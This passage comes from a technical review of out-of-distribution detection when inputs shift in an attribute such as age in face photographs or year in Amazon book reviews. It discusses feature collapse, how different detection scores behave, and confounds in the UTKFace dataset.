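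Choosing the components requires examples of the unfamiliar data. Li and colleagues also found that the best components for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others. Their test sets contained new classes, but the same arithmetic applies to a change of age. Someone who knew in advance that children would appear could select features that vary with age, but would select different ones if they expected dim photographs.

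### When the input changes and the features do not

The table leaves out inputs that lie far from the boundary and overlap the training features. Park and colleagues exclude this combination, saying that such a dataset "is not a distributionally shifted dataset". That would be right if "distribution" meant the distribution of features, but they define the task in terms of inputs, and a network can map very different inputs to the same features.

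To see this in the example, give every input a third property, $x_3$, which the network discards:

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = (x_1, x_2)$$

Suppose $x_3$ is 0 throughout training and 100 in use, with everything else unchanged. The features have the same distribution as before, and so does any score that a detector computes from them, even though a person looking at the inputs might see the difference at once. The hit rate equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold, so the AUROC is 50%.

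If the network discards most of the difference but not all of it, there is still a ceiling on detection. For any detector that sees only the features,

$$\text{hit rate} - \text{false-alarm rate} \;\le\; \sup_{B}\,\bigl|P_{\text{in}}(f(x)\in B) - P_{\text{out}}(f(x)\in B)\bigr|$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference, over all regions $B$ of feature space, between the two sets of inputs' probabilities of falling in $B$. If this difference is at most 10 percentage points, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate can detect at most 15% of the shifted inputs. This limit applies to MSP, energy and the Mahalanobis score on the last layer, but not to ODIN, which also uses the pixels.

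Accepting a child's face despite the shift in age may do little harm if the network ignores age and still tells male from female faces correctly. But an input can be misclassified even when its features overlap with the training features. Suppose the network relied heavily on hair length and then received photographs from a decade when many men wore their hair long. Those men's features could fall in the middle of the female cluster. The network would then classify them as women with high confidence, and neither type of score would flag them.

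Researchers call the general phenomenon feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it in two dimensions. The training data are two Gaussian blobs, and a grid of unrelated points covers the plane around them. An unconstrained network maps the whole plane almost onto a line, and one point that started far from both blobs ends up on top of the training data.

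Van Amersfoort and colleagues studied networks that pass their features to a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain as an input moves away from the training data. That safeguard is useless if the features don't move. To preserve distances, they required the network to satisfy a two-sided limit:

$$L_1\,\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|f(x)-f(x')\| \;\le\; L_2\,\|x-x'\|$$

The lower limit stops the network from mapping different inputs to one place, and the upper limit stops small changes in an input from causing large changes in the output. In the standard test with CIFAR-10 and house numbers, one such model had an AUROC of 49.8% without the constraint and 95.9% with it. Accuracy on familiar images was high in both versions, at 93.6% and 95.7%, so the problem could not be detected from accuracy. A second model's AUROC improved from 87.6% to 95.8%. The constrained and unconstrained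 versions also used different network designs, so the constraint may not explain all of the improvement. Van Amersfoort and colleagues prove that one of these training objectives directly rewards collapsed features, which need not be true of an ordinary classifier.

However, ordinary classifiers can discard information for other reasons. According to *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), they can learn to ignore a large part of the input, and the resulting collapse makes detection from high-level features impossible. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) connects this with neural collapse, the tendency of a trained classifier to give inputs of the same class similar or even identical features. If a classifier gives all the women in the training set nearly the same features, its last layer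 retains little that distinguishes one woman from another, and may lose information about age. Neural collapse describes classes the network has already learned to sort, so it does not establish how the network represents a face of an unseen age.

Park and colleagues give an example of collapse in an appendix. A model that tells apples from bananas by colour alone cannot recognise that a fire engine is unusual. The fire engine belongs to a new class. The equivalent attribute shift would be a red apple the size of a football, which the model would accept just as readily.

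Li and colleagues produced a real case by training a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showing it dogs. The network classified the three training classes with 95% accuracy, but the features of the dogs almost entirely overlapped those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, close to chance. The task had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. The unfamiliar inputs here also came from a new class, but Long and colleagues found the same near-chance result with merged dog breeds, where the class stays the same.

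### How to tell lost information from a poor score

An AUROC near 50% can occur even when the features have not collapsed, because the score may make poor use of them. In Park and colleagues' experiment, the last-layer Mahalanobis score was close to chance for one-year-olds, while MSP, computed from the same features, reached about 80%. The features therefore did differ between infants and adults, but the Mahalanobis score did not detect the difference. Scores summed over all layers also did better than last-layer distance on these faces, which suggests that earlier layers keep information about age in a form that distance can detect more easily.

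Overlapping distances don't prove collapse either, because different features can lie at the same distance. In the two-dimensional example, $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$ both have a squared distance of 4 but very different class probabilities. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that collapsed features must lie at the same distances from the class centres as familiar ones, so if the two sets of scores do not overlap at all, no collapse has occurred.

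A more direct check is to train a new detector on the features of images labeled as familiar or unfamiliar. Li and colleagues did this with a linear classifier. They call it an oracle, because a detector in use would never have such labels, and they treat the gap between its AUROC and 100% as irreducible error. Even with features from DINOv2, a very large model trained on images from the internet, this error was more than 5% when the unfamiliar images came from *ImageNet-OOD*. "Irreducible" is slightly too strong, because the oracle can draw only a flat boundary, and a detector with a curved one, such as a distance score, could in principle beat it. The oracle is still a far better test of lost information than the AUROC of a single detector.

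Some information in the features is lost when the classifier computes class scores. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose that the small weights a classifier learns help to tell known classes apart, but also suppress features that would have helped to tell known inputs from unknown ones. Their detector uses the features both before and after this weighting, and removing either part made it worse. The experiments concern new classes rather than attribute shift, but the two-dimensional example shows a similar loss. The weight on $x_2$ is zero, so a confidence-based score ignores the feature that a distance-based score uses to detect a sideways shift.

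In the example, a detector that used both types of score and raised an alarm when either crossed its threshold would flag all three points, but it would raise more false alarms or need stricter thresholds. Li and colleagues tried simply adding a normalised MSP to a normalised Mahalanobis score. This helped some networks to detect photographs of textures, but brought no clear advantage on images of plants and animals or on *ImageNet-OOD*. When familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same features, they can't be distinguished by adding two scores that both depend on those features.

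A detector could also use disagreement among several networks. Park and colleagues note that this should reveal inputs near the boundary, since each network's boundary is in a slightly different place. Li and colleagues object that the disagreement is still about the label, and that it shrinks as the training data grows. In their test with a probabilistic last layer, more data made detection worse, until it was close to the level of a single ordinary classifier. In the face task, more photographs of 26-year-olds would probably make the networks agree more about 26-year-olds without teaching any of them what a child looks like.

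Forcing a network to keep every feature of its input can also make it perform worse, because features that the task does not need can mislead it. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) compared ways to prevent collapse. When the network was trained to reconstruct its input, some features irrelevant to the task still collapsed completely. Two-sided distance limits did reduce collapse, mostly because of residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. But a digit classifier whose design made it encode colour as well performed worse on coloured digits.

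Li and colleagues take this point further, arguing that engineers choose network designs and training methods to keep the output the same when an object moves across the picture or the lighting varies, while a detector that relies on that output needs it to change when the input does. Park and colleagues used such a method to train their face network, randomly altering the training photographs in ways that include crops and colour changes. This would train the network to ignore framing and colour, but would not directly train it to ignore age.

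### Detectors that react strongly to style

Yang and colleagues found in *ImageNet-OOD* that detectors tended to pick up changes in the appearance of known classes, which is surprising if networks discard so much. They ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K, and compared known classes in an unfamiliar style with new classes in a familiar one. The unfamiliar styles came from ImageNet-Sketch and from ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Yang and colleagues also used the blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged photographs of ImageNet-C.

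In the table, known classes count as familiar and the new classes of *ImageNet-OOD* as unfamiliar. A detector that reacted only to new classes would score well above 50% in every column. ViM combines the features with the class scores.

| Score | Renditions vs new classes (AUROC, %) | Sketches vs new classes | Damaged photographs vs new classes | Ordinary ImageNet vs new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
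| MSP | 48.0 | 46.4 | 55.5 | 79.8 |
| Energy | 38.9 | 39.9 | 51.5 | 79.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 37.8 | 30.7 | 43.6 | 64.8 |
| KNN | 36.9 | 26.3 | 39.7 | 59.3 |
| ViM | 35.9 | 31.8 | 46.4 | 79.8 |

Energy ranks a painting or toy version of a known class as more unusual than an ordinary photograph of a new class about 61% of the time. KNN does the same for sketches almost 74% of the time. Results for damaged images are more mixed, since five of the nine detectors stayed slightly above 50% on ImageNet-C. MSP was the least sensitive to style. On all five pairs of datasets, it was also the best of the nine at failure detection, where the target is any input that the classifier gets wrong.

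Greater distance from the training data does not explain the result. To rule it out, Yang and colleagues divided each of the two datasets into 100 subsets by distance from the nearest ImageNet image, using a separate network trained without labels on other photographs, and fitted a line relating AUROC to distance. For energy, the line started between 85.0% and 87.4% for renditions and between 75.5% and 77.9% for new classes. ViM and another detector, ReAct, also showed a clear gap, but the ranges for MSP overlapped.

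Before the zoom, every score ranked the ostrich photograph as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images. After the zoom, it ranked above 95.3% of them under MSP, 83.7% under energy, 61.6% under ViM and 61.4% under ReAct. This is only one photograph, but a broader comparison points the same way. Yang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of the new-class images, then counted how many correctly classified images it would also reject. Among those correctly classified images, MSP rejected 18.0% of ordinary photographs and 41.9% of renditions, while Mahalanobis rejected 59.0% and 80.2%. Since the classifier had labelled all of these images correctly, the detectors were not reacting only to its mistakes.

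Some of this sensitivity exists before a network is trained. Yang and colleagues ran the detectors on five networks with random weights, for which no input is familiar and every AUROC should be about 50%. New-class images did come out near 50%, but the detectors scored blurred photographs as unusual, and noisy photographs and renditions as typical. Evidently, the design of the network and the formula of the score can favour some kinds of picture without any training. This can't explain the results for renditions in trained networks, where renditions looked unusual, so training must have reversed the order.

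### Whether age behaves like a change of style

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) offers a mechanism for large changes of style. The researchers found that as inputs move away from the training data, a classifier's output tends to drift towards a fixed answer, roughly the class frequencies in training. For a male/female classifier trained on balanced data, that would be 50% each. They measured the size of a shift by training a small model to tell the training data from the shifted data. The more easily it could tell them apart, the closer the classifier's outputs came to the fixed answer. The pattern held across eight datasets with different kinds of shift, including renditions, sketches and corrupted images.

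Kang and colleagues traced the drift through the layers of networks that classify digits and small photographs. The weights of each layer respond mainly to a limited set of directions, and the features of familiar inputs tend to lie along them. Rotating the digits or adding noise to the photographs left less of each feature vector in those directions, so the signal shrank from layer to layer. By the final layer, the constants built into the network largely determined the output.

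This would make a sketch easy to detect. A weaker signal lowers the class scores, which reduces both MSP and negative energy. It may also leave the features away from every class cluster, where distance-based detectors can flag them. This last step is an inference, but it fits the large change in Mahalanobis and KNN scores on sketches.

A change of age probably works differently, because a photograph of a four-year-old has the edges, skin tones and lighting of any other photograph. A network trained on adult faces should therefore respond to it with a signal of roughly normal strength. Age instead changes how clearly the face looks male or female. The features would then move along the line between the two clusters but stay within the region the training data occupy, where Park and colleagues' plots show most of the younger faces. The strength of the signal is a guess, because Kang and colleagues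 did not test a male/female classifier on children.

The number of classes probably matters too. An ImageNet network needs many visual properties to separate 1,000 classes, so a change of style can disturb its output in many ways, while a male/female network has to make only one distinction. In Long and colleagues' linear analysis, the directions that affect the class scores can span up to 999 dimensions with 1,000 classes, but only one with two classes. If this carries over to deep networks, a two-class face network will be less sensitive than Yang and colleagues' ImageNet measurements suggest. None of their experiments varied the number of classes, though.

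A closer crop alone lowered the ostrich's rank, so framing may also affect the results for photographs of babies, as noted earlier. Comparing babies and adults in photographs with the same crop would show whether a detector reacts to age.

Kang and colleagues' general trend held for text as well as images, but the book reviews in Park and colleagues' data do not fit it, because the classifier became more confident as the reviews got later. One possible reason is that the later reviews contained a higher proportion of the words that a sentiment classifier relies on. Stronger evidence for a class would move inputs away from the decision boundary, whereas younger faces move towards it because the evidence for their class is weaker.

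## Apparent age in face images

The evidence that younger faces move towards the decision boundary comes from one experiment on UTKFace. The numbers are clear enough, but their interpretation depends on how the dataset's makers collected the photographs and decided each person's age.

### The UTKFace test

UTKFace contains more than 20,000 faces with labelled ages from 0 to 116. Park and colleagues compared the 1,282 faces labelled 26 with groups of younger faces, merging neighbouring ages where necessary so that each group had at least 200 photographs. This produced 15 groups: single years from 25 to 21, then 19–20, 17–18, 15–16, 12–14, 9–11, 7–8, 5–6 and 3–4, and separate groups for ages 2 and 1.

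Their classifier was ResNet18, a small convolutional network that had already learned to recognise objects in ImageNet. They added one layer for the features and one for the class scores, then trained it for 100 passes through the data. They repeated the training with five random seeds and averaged the results. The table gives AUROC in per cent for most of the groups, with the Mahalanobis and Gram-matrix scores computed from the last layer of features only:

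| Labelled age | MSP | Energy | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Gram matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 49.7 | 49.5 | 46.8 | 50.0 | 51.5 |
| 23 | 50.1 | 49.8 | 48.5 | 47.9 | 52.3 |
| 21 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 51.3 | 49.5 | 52.5 |
| 19–20 | 55.9 | 55.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| 17–18 | 62.4 | 62.0 | 56.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 |
| 15–16 | 69.4 | 68.7 | 60.1 | 59.9 | 56.6 |
| 12–14 | 76.1 | 75.5 | 69.2 | 57.7 | 57.7 |
| 9–11 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 56.0 | 55.9 |
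| 5–6 | 79.6 | 79.2 | 80.5 | 53.2 | 55.4 |
| 3–4 | 79.8 | 79.0 | 85.5 | 56.4 | 55.4 |
| 1 | 80.7 | 79.9 | 90.7 | 51.2 | 52.9 |

Between 25 and 21, no score gets above 53.8%, and the small ups and downs in that range mean little. When a detector can't tell two groups of $n$ and $m$ faces apart, its AUROC still varies around 50% with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+m+1}{12\,nm}}$$

With 200 younger faces and, say, 256 held-out adults (a fifth of the 1,282), the error is 2.7 percentage points. Averaging over seeds does not remove it, because every run scores the same younger faces. MSP, energy, ODIN and Mahalanobis all do slightly worse at age 23 than at 24, probably because of the particular faces in those two groups. By this standard, the 19–20 group is borderline, and 17–18 is the first group that MSP clearly detects.

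MSP then rises quickly until about age 13 and levels off just below 81%. This fits with the features moving into the space between the two clusters. Boys' and girls' faces differ less before puberty, so a face in its early teens already lacks many of the cues that separate adult men from adult women, and a younger face lacks only a few more.

### How many children a detector would catch

The AUROC figures make MSP look more useful than it would be in practice. With the threshold set so that 95% of the 26-year-olds pass, Park and colleagues report these hit rates:

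| Labelled age | MSP (%) | ODIN (%) | Mahalanobis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–16 | 15.2 | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| 5–6 | 19.2 | 28.5 | 5.6 |
| 3–4 | 16.3 | 31.9 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 12.7 | 47.5 | 4.9 |

If the four-year-old girl is typical of her group, MSP has about a one in six chance of flagging her and ODIN about one in three. MSP catches only 12.7% of one-year-olds, although its AUROC is 80.7%. If the scores of adults and infants formed two bell curves of equal width, that AUROC would give a detection rate of about 34%, so the real distributions must have a different shape. Most adults evidently get very high confidence and most infants somewhat less, so the adult scores higher in most adult-infant pairs. But the threshold lies among the scores of the few adults whose sex the network classifies with low confidence, and 87% of the infants score above it. The features of most infants have therefore moved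 only part of the way to the decision boundary, as the plots also suggest.

ODIN is worse than MSP for teenagers and better for small children. With two classes, the difference has to come from ODIN's change to the pixels, and a short calculation shows what that change adds. MSP ranks faces by the gap $g(x)$ between the two class scores, and ODIN ranks them by the gap for the altered picture $\tilde{x}$. If each pixel moves by only a small $\varepsilon$,

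$$g(\tilde{x}) \approx g(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x g(x)\|_1$$

The last term sums how strongly the gap responds to each pixel. ODIN therefore scores a face as more familiar if small changes to the picture would make the network much more confident. Since the extra term raises the AUROC for one-year-olds by ten points, the gap must generally respond less to pixels in infant faces than in adult faces. Perhaps infant faces have few male or female cues that small changes could strengthen. But blurred or evenly lit photographs might have the same effect, in which case ODIN would partly be detecting a style of baby photograph.

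The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score peaks at 59.9% for 15- and 16-year-olds and falls back to chance for infants, for no obvious reason. A modified training loss raised the AUROC for one-year-olds to 90.3%. Without that change, summing over all layers of the network gave 65.8% for Mahalanobis and 80.3% for Gram matrices. The classifier from *Generalized ODIN* compares the direction of the features with the direction of each class's weights. Its AUROC for one-year-olds was 43.3%, which means its scores ranked them as slightly more typical than the adults it was trained on.

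### What "26" means in UTKFace

AICIP, the research group that distributes the dataset, says that an algorithm called DEX estimated the age, gender and race labels, and that a human annotator then checked them. DEX is a set of 20 networks that estimate age from a photograph. Its developers trained it on celebrity photographs from IMDb and Wikipedia, and then, according to ETH Zurich's *IMDB-WIKI* page, on faces labelled with their apparent age.

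*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation* (2023) defines apparent age as the age that observers would be expected to give. A photograph contains everything that determines apparent age but is compatible with several real ages. The paper adds that DEX should make no errors on UTKFace, since DEX produced the dataset's labels. *Dual-reference Age Synthesis* (2019) instead calls these labels real ages, while *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022) considers the exact numbers "likely misspecified" and sorts the faces into four broad age bands.

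If the labels are read as real ages, errors in them could explain part of the flat stretch between 25 and 21. Suppose the real ages of people with the same label are spread around it with a standard deviation of four years. A detector given everyone's real age would then separate faces labelled 25 from those labelled 26 with an AUROC of only 57%. It would reach 81% for faces labelled 21, but no score in the table exceeds 54%. Most of the flat stretch must therefore have another cause, presumably that the features a network uses to tell men from women change little between 21 and 26.

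Apparent age is arguably a better attribute than real age for testing detectors, because a detector uses only the pixels, and a 26-year-old who looks 19 resembles the 19-year-olds in the images. But using apparent age also makes the test easier. DEX sorted the faces by age cues that a convolutional network can detect, and the detector under test is built on another convolutional network. A hospital or school that calculates ages from dates of birth would probably get a less regular curve.

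The gender labels have the same origin, which matters most for infants. Park and colleagues' main text reports the classifier's accuracy only for 26-year-olds, so it doesn't show whether the classifier also gets younger faces wrong. Measuring accuracy on one-year-olds would help, but if DEX and the annotator had to guess a baby's gender from the photograph, some of the labels will be wrong too. An accuracy of 60% could then reflect the classifier's errors or incorrect labels. Using photographs whose captions state the child's sex would reduce this ambiguity.

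### What else changes between 26 and 1

Some differences between age groups are ones an age test should measure. *Dual-reference Age Synthesis* notes that children under ten differ from teenagers and adults in the shape of the face and the distance between the eyes. However, the source of the photographs also changes between age groups, which is a problem for the test.

UTKFace grew out of a project on artificially ageing faces, described in *Age Progression/Regression by Conditional Adversarial Autoencoder* (Zhang, Song and Qi, 2017). Zhang and colleagues took about 3,000 photographs from two existing collections, MORPH and CACD. Both had few newborn or very old faces, so the team collected another 7,670 from Bing and Google with search terms such as "baby", "boy" and "15 years old". The total of about 10,670 is about half the size of the public dataset, so the proportions from each source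 may differ in the version that Park and colleagues used. Lin and colleagues list the same three sources for the public version.

According to *Learning Continuous Face Age Progression* (2019), MORPH covers ages 16 to 77 and CACD ages 14 to 62. Photographs of children under 14 must therefore come almost entirely from the web search, while photographs of 26-year-olds can come from all three sources. MORPH photographs mostly show people facing the camera with a neutral expression under even light, while CACD photographs vary more. MSP rises fastest as age falls from about 18 to 13, and this range includes the ages at which first MORPH and then CACD has no more photographs. The curve alone is therefore not enough to separate the effect of puberty from the effect of a change in source.

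It is possible to work out how large such an effect could be. Suppose a detector responded only to whether a photograph came from the web search. If $p_{\text{young}}$ and $p_{26}$ are the shares of web photographs in the two groups, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_{\text{young}} - p_{26}}{2}$$

If all the infant photographs but only 60% of those of 26-year-olds came from the web, the difference in source alone would give an AUROC of 70%. The two shares would have to differ by 61 percentage points to reach MSP's 80.7% this way, and by 81 to reach ODIN's 90.7%. Gaps this large can't be ruled out, because nobody seems to have published the mix of sources by age.

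From about age 13 down to 1, the image source is nearly constant, yet ODIN rises from 69.2% to 90.7%. A switch from curated collections to web photographs can't explain that rise, although a search for "baby" may still return a different kind of picture than a search for "boy". MSP gains less than five points over the same range, so most of its rise happens where the sources change. But MSP responds only to uncertainty about the person's sex, and puberty is a more direct reason for that uncertainty than a change of camera or pose.

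The ethnic mix could also differ between age groups. *Reducing Racial Bias in Facial Age Prediction using Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) counts 10,078 Caucasian, 4,526 African, 3,975 Indian, 3,434 Asian and 1,692 other faces in UTKFace, but these totals cover all ages. If the children's groups had a different mix, that alone could raise or lower the AUROC.

Anyone with the dataset could easily test much of this. Each filename records the person's labelled age, gender and race and when the photograph was added to the collection, so a researcher could match children with adults of the same labelled race from the same batch. The researcher could also match images on lighting and sharpness, using the measures in *CIFA* (2026), a method for auditing face datasets including UTKFace. *CIFA* estimates lighting from average brightness and sharpness from the variance of the Laplacian, a filter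 that responds to edges, then sorts the images into low, medium and high groups. If one-year-olds still stood out from 26-year-olds in images of similar brightness and sharpness, the case for an effect of age would be considerably stronger.

### When age is the label

Lin and colleagues' *Face4FairShifts* also contains faces of many ages, but in its tests the classifier predicts age. The annotation guide defines the three age classes as roughly 0 to 30 ("teenager"), 30 to 60 ("middle") and over 60 ("elderly"). The four-year-old girl and a 26-year-old woman would both be classed as "teenager".

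In the test closest to attribute shift, the unfamiliar inputs differ in visual style. Lin and colleagues trained on three of the dataset's four styles, treated the remaining one as unfamiliar, and repeated this until each style had been left out once. In one of the four rounds, then, the network learned from art, cartoons and sketches, and ordinary photographs were the unfamiliar data. Averaged over the rounds, the five detectors had nearly the same AUROC:

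| Detector | What it measures | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DDU | How well the features fit the distribution of training features | 66.3 |
| MSP | Probability of the winning class | 66.0 |
| Energy | Overall size of the class scores | 65.5 |
| Entropy | How evenly the probability is spread over the classes | 64.8 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary drawn around the training data | 64.3 |

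MSP was worse at detecting cartoons than at detecting infants in Park and colleagues' test, even though people can easily tell a cartoon from a photograph. The reason may be that Park and colleagues' network had seen only one age in training, whereas the network tested on cartoons had seen three styles and could learn that style has little to do with age. MSP showed a similar weakness in Long and colleagues' DomainNet experiments, where networks trained on five styles were tested on a sixth. The two face experiments also differ in their images, labels and number of classes, so their figures do not show whether a change in age or in style is harder to detect.

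In a separate test, Lin and colleagues left the elderly class out of training and treated elderly faces as unfamiliar. This tests a semantic shift, so it doesn't show how a male/female classifier would respond to a 70-year-old's face.

### Ethnicity and sex

The same paper contains what may be the most direct measurement of how detection scores respond to ethnicity. Lin and colleagues also ran the style test on FairFace, a dataset of 108,501 photographs in seven racial groups. Each group took the place of a style, so the network learned to predict age from six groups and was then tested on the seventh. The average AUROC was 52.4% for DDU and between 51% and 52% for MSP, so neither detector did much better than chance at recognising that a face came from a group the network had never seen.

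There are at least two possible reasons. Training on six groups may have taught the network to disregard ethnicity when estimating age, much as Long and colleagues' merged network may have learned to disregard dog breeds. The groups also overlap in appearance. FairFace separates Latino, Middle Eastern and White faces, for example, so a held-out group may look much like one used in training. An average over seven groups could also hide one that is easy to detect.

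A detector that ignores ethnicity is desirable if the classifier works equally well for everyone, but it may not. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and Schiltz (2026) labelled 16,256 photographs by perceived ethnicity and sex and trained systems to find faces in them. The systems did notably worse on the faces of Black people, and leaving Black people out of the training data increased the disparity between groups more than leaving out any other group. Finding faces is a different task from estimating age, but if an age classifier had a similar disparity and its detector ignored ethnicity, the classifier would make more mistakes on an unfamiliar group and the detector would not flag those inputs.

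False-alarm rates can also differ between groups of in-distribution people, because the usual procedure sets only the average rate, here 5%. African faces make up 19% of UTKFace. If their share is the same among 26-year-olds, a detector could wrongly flag 10% of the African faces at that age and 3.8% of the others and still meet the 5% target. Published work on out-of-distribution scores rarely seems to compare false-alarm rates across groups.

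Balancing the training data may not be a sufficient remedy, as research in a related field, the detection of computer-generated faces, suggests. *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection* (2025) measured how single attributes, such as being a man, altered detectors' hit rates. It found effects in some detectors, but no strong correlation between these effects and how common each attribute was in the training data. The study suggests that the design of the network and the way it learns may be responsible.

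### Older faces

Park and colleagues tested only faces younger than 26, although UTKFace contains many older ones. There is little reason to expect the curve to be symmetrical. Adults keep most of the facial differences between men and women as they age, so a 60-year-old man's features might stay inside the male cluster. They might even move further from the boundary, for example if he is bald and the network associates baldness with men. MSP would then rate him as more typical than the 26-year-olds, and its AUROC for such men would fall below 50%.

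Studies of face detection show that software handles older faces differently. Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021), in *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, added 15 kinds of noise, blur and other damage to photographs from four datasets, including UTKFace, and sent them to services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They counted an error whenever a service found a different number of faces than it had found in the clean photograph. Errors were more common for older people in every dataset, and in one dataset the odds of an error were 31% higher for the oldest group than for the youngest. Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?*, found the same tendency in three leading academic systems.

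These results concern damaged photographs and systems trained on people of many ages, so they don't predict how a network trained only on 26-year-olds would score a clean photograph of an elderly person. They do suggest that findings about children may not apply to elderly people.

### The same person at two ages

People of different ages may also differ in other ways, so a stricter test would compare photographs of the same people at different ages. MORPH has photographs of some subjects spanning up to 33 years, but none of anyone under 16. The FG-NET collection has 1,002 photographs of 82 people between the ages of 0 and 69, which is too few to train a large network but could be enough to test a detector. Testing on it would hold identity, sex and ethnicity constant, but not the camera, because a person's childhood photographs are decades older than the recent ones.

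Software that changes the age of a face could keep the background and lighting the same. The method that Zhang, Song and Qi built with their collection does this, but it doesn't fully preserve identity. They showed volunteers an artificially aged face beside a real photograph of the same person at about that age. In 48% of 3,208 votes, volunteers said that the two showed the same person. In 30% they said that they did not, and in 22% they were unsure.

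Editing is least reliable for the faces that matter most here, including those of infants. *FLUID* (2025), a tool that disguises people's identities in photographs, relies on an image generator trained on celebrity faces. It sometimes gives infants adult-like features or severely distorts their faces, and it occasionally makes faces from ethnic minorities look more White. If age-editing software made the same errors, a detector could miss an edited infant face because it still looked adult, or flag it because of the distortion rather than the age.

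A fair test would compare edited pictures with other edited pictures. The researcher could run each 26-year-old's photograph through the software twice, with the target age set first to 26 and then to 4, and compare the scores of the two outputs. Both would then contain traces of the editing, although the age-4 version would probably contain more.

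## Year and writing style in text

Websites record when customers post reviews, so the year of a review doesn't have to be estimated, unlike the ages in UTKFace. Park and colleagues used these dates to build a test in which the classifier's task stays the same but the reviews become more recent.

### The Amazon book-review test

Park and colleagues used book reviews from the public Amazon Review collection. Their in-distribution data were 24,000 reviews from 2005, and they drew 1,500 positive and 1,500 negative reviews from each year from 2006 to 2014. They trained a small four-layer Transformer, a network that interprets each word in relation to the others, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. It correctly classified 85.3% of test reviews from 2005. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over five training runs. The last column gives the Mahalanobis score's hit rate at a 5%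 false-alarm rate.

| Year | MSP | ODIN | Energy | Mahalanobis | Hit rate, Mahalanobis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 49.6 | 49.6 | 49.5 | 51.5 | 5.4 |
| 2007 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 47.7 | 56.8 | 8.2 |
| 2008 | 48.4 | 48.4 | 47.5 | 55.2 | 8.1 |
| 2009 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 47.8 | 53.7 | 7.7 |
| 2010 | 48.1 | 48.7 | 47.9 | 54.0 | 7.8 |
| 2011 | 48.1 | 47.3 | 45.7 | 55.6 | 7.4 |
| 2012 | 45.7 | 45.5 | 42.0 | 63.3 | 14.2 |
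| 2013 | 38.2 | 43.0 | 38.2 | 75.5 | 25.9 |
| 2014 | 38.9 | 43.7 | 38.8 | 76.8 | 25.8 |

On faces, MSP worked and the Mahalanobis score failed, but on reviews the order is reversed. Given one random review from 2014 and one from 2005, the classifier is more confident about the newer one 61% of the time. MSP flags only 3.8% of the 2014 reviews, fewer than the 5% of familiar reviews it flags by mistake. The Mahalanobis score does much better but still misses about three in four of the 2014 reviews. Summing it over all layers, which helped on faces, makes no difference (76.5% for 2014).

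The curve is also uneven. If a tenth of the 2005 reviews served as test data, chance would move each AUROC by only about 0.8 points, so the fall from 56.8% in 2007 to 53.7% in 2009 is probably real. Between 2011 and 2013, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rises by 20 points and that of MSP falls by 10. A slow drift in how people write would not produce so sudden a change. Customers may have started to post reviews differently, for example from phones or e-readers, or to review different books, but the AUROC figures are not enough to distinguish between such causes.

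### Why the classifier is more confident about later reviews

Park and colleagues found that reviews gradually became shorter over the years. They also trained a separate sentiment classifier on word counts, listed the 100 words it relied on most, and chose the important ones by hand. The share of these words in a review rose gradually. They conclude that time had changed the features the task depends on.

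A shorter review can have a higher share of sentiment words but fewer of them in total. For example, eight sentiment words make up 4% of a 200-word review, and four make up 8% of a 50-word review. A classifier that added up the evidence from each word would be less confident about the short review, while one that averaged it would be more confident. The rise in confidence suggests that the Transformer behaves more like the classifier that averages.

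Length could also raise confidence with no change in vocabulary at all, because an average over few words fluctuates more than an average over many. To compare the two explanations, let the evidence for the correct label (the gap between the two class scores) follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A mean of 1.05 then gives the observed accuracy of 85.3%. Two quite different changes lead to nearly the same AUROC for MSP:

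| Change in the later reviews | AUROC of MSP (%) | Accuracy on the later reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence is stronger on average (mean 1.48, same spread) | 39 | 93 |
| Evidence only fluctuates more (same mean, twice the spread) | 38 | 70 |

In the first case, the later reviews are easier to classify. In the second, the classifier is more often very sure and also more often wrong. Reviews a quarter as long would produce this second pattern if words were independent. Accuracy on the 2014 reviews would show which case is correct, but Park and colleagues report accuracy only for 2005. Their plots favour the first case, because the later reviews move away from the decision boundary.

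The Mahalanobis score could be responding to length as well. Suppose there were just two features, each an average over independent words. Short reviews would then scatter more widely around the class centres, and the score would separate them from long ones with

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{L_{\text{in}}}{L_{\text{in}} + L_{\text{new}}}$$

where $L_{\text{in}}$ and $L_{\text{new}}$ are the lengths of the familiar and new reviews. For 200 and 50 words, this is 80%. A Transformer's features are not a plain average of independent words, so this is no estimate of the real effect, but length alone could evidently be enough.

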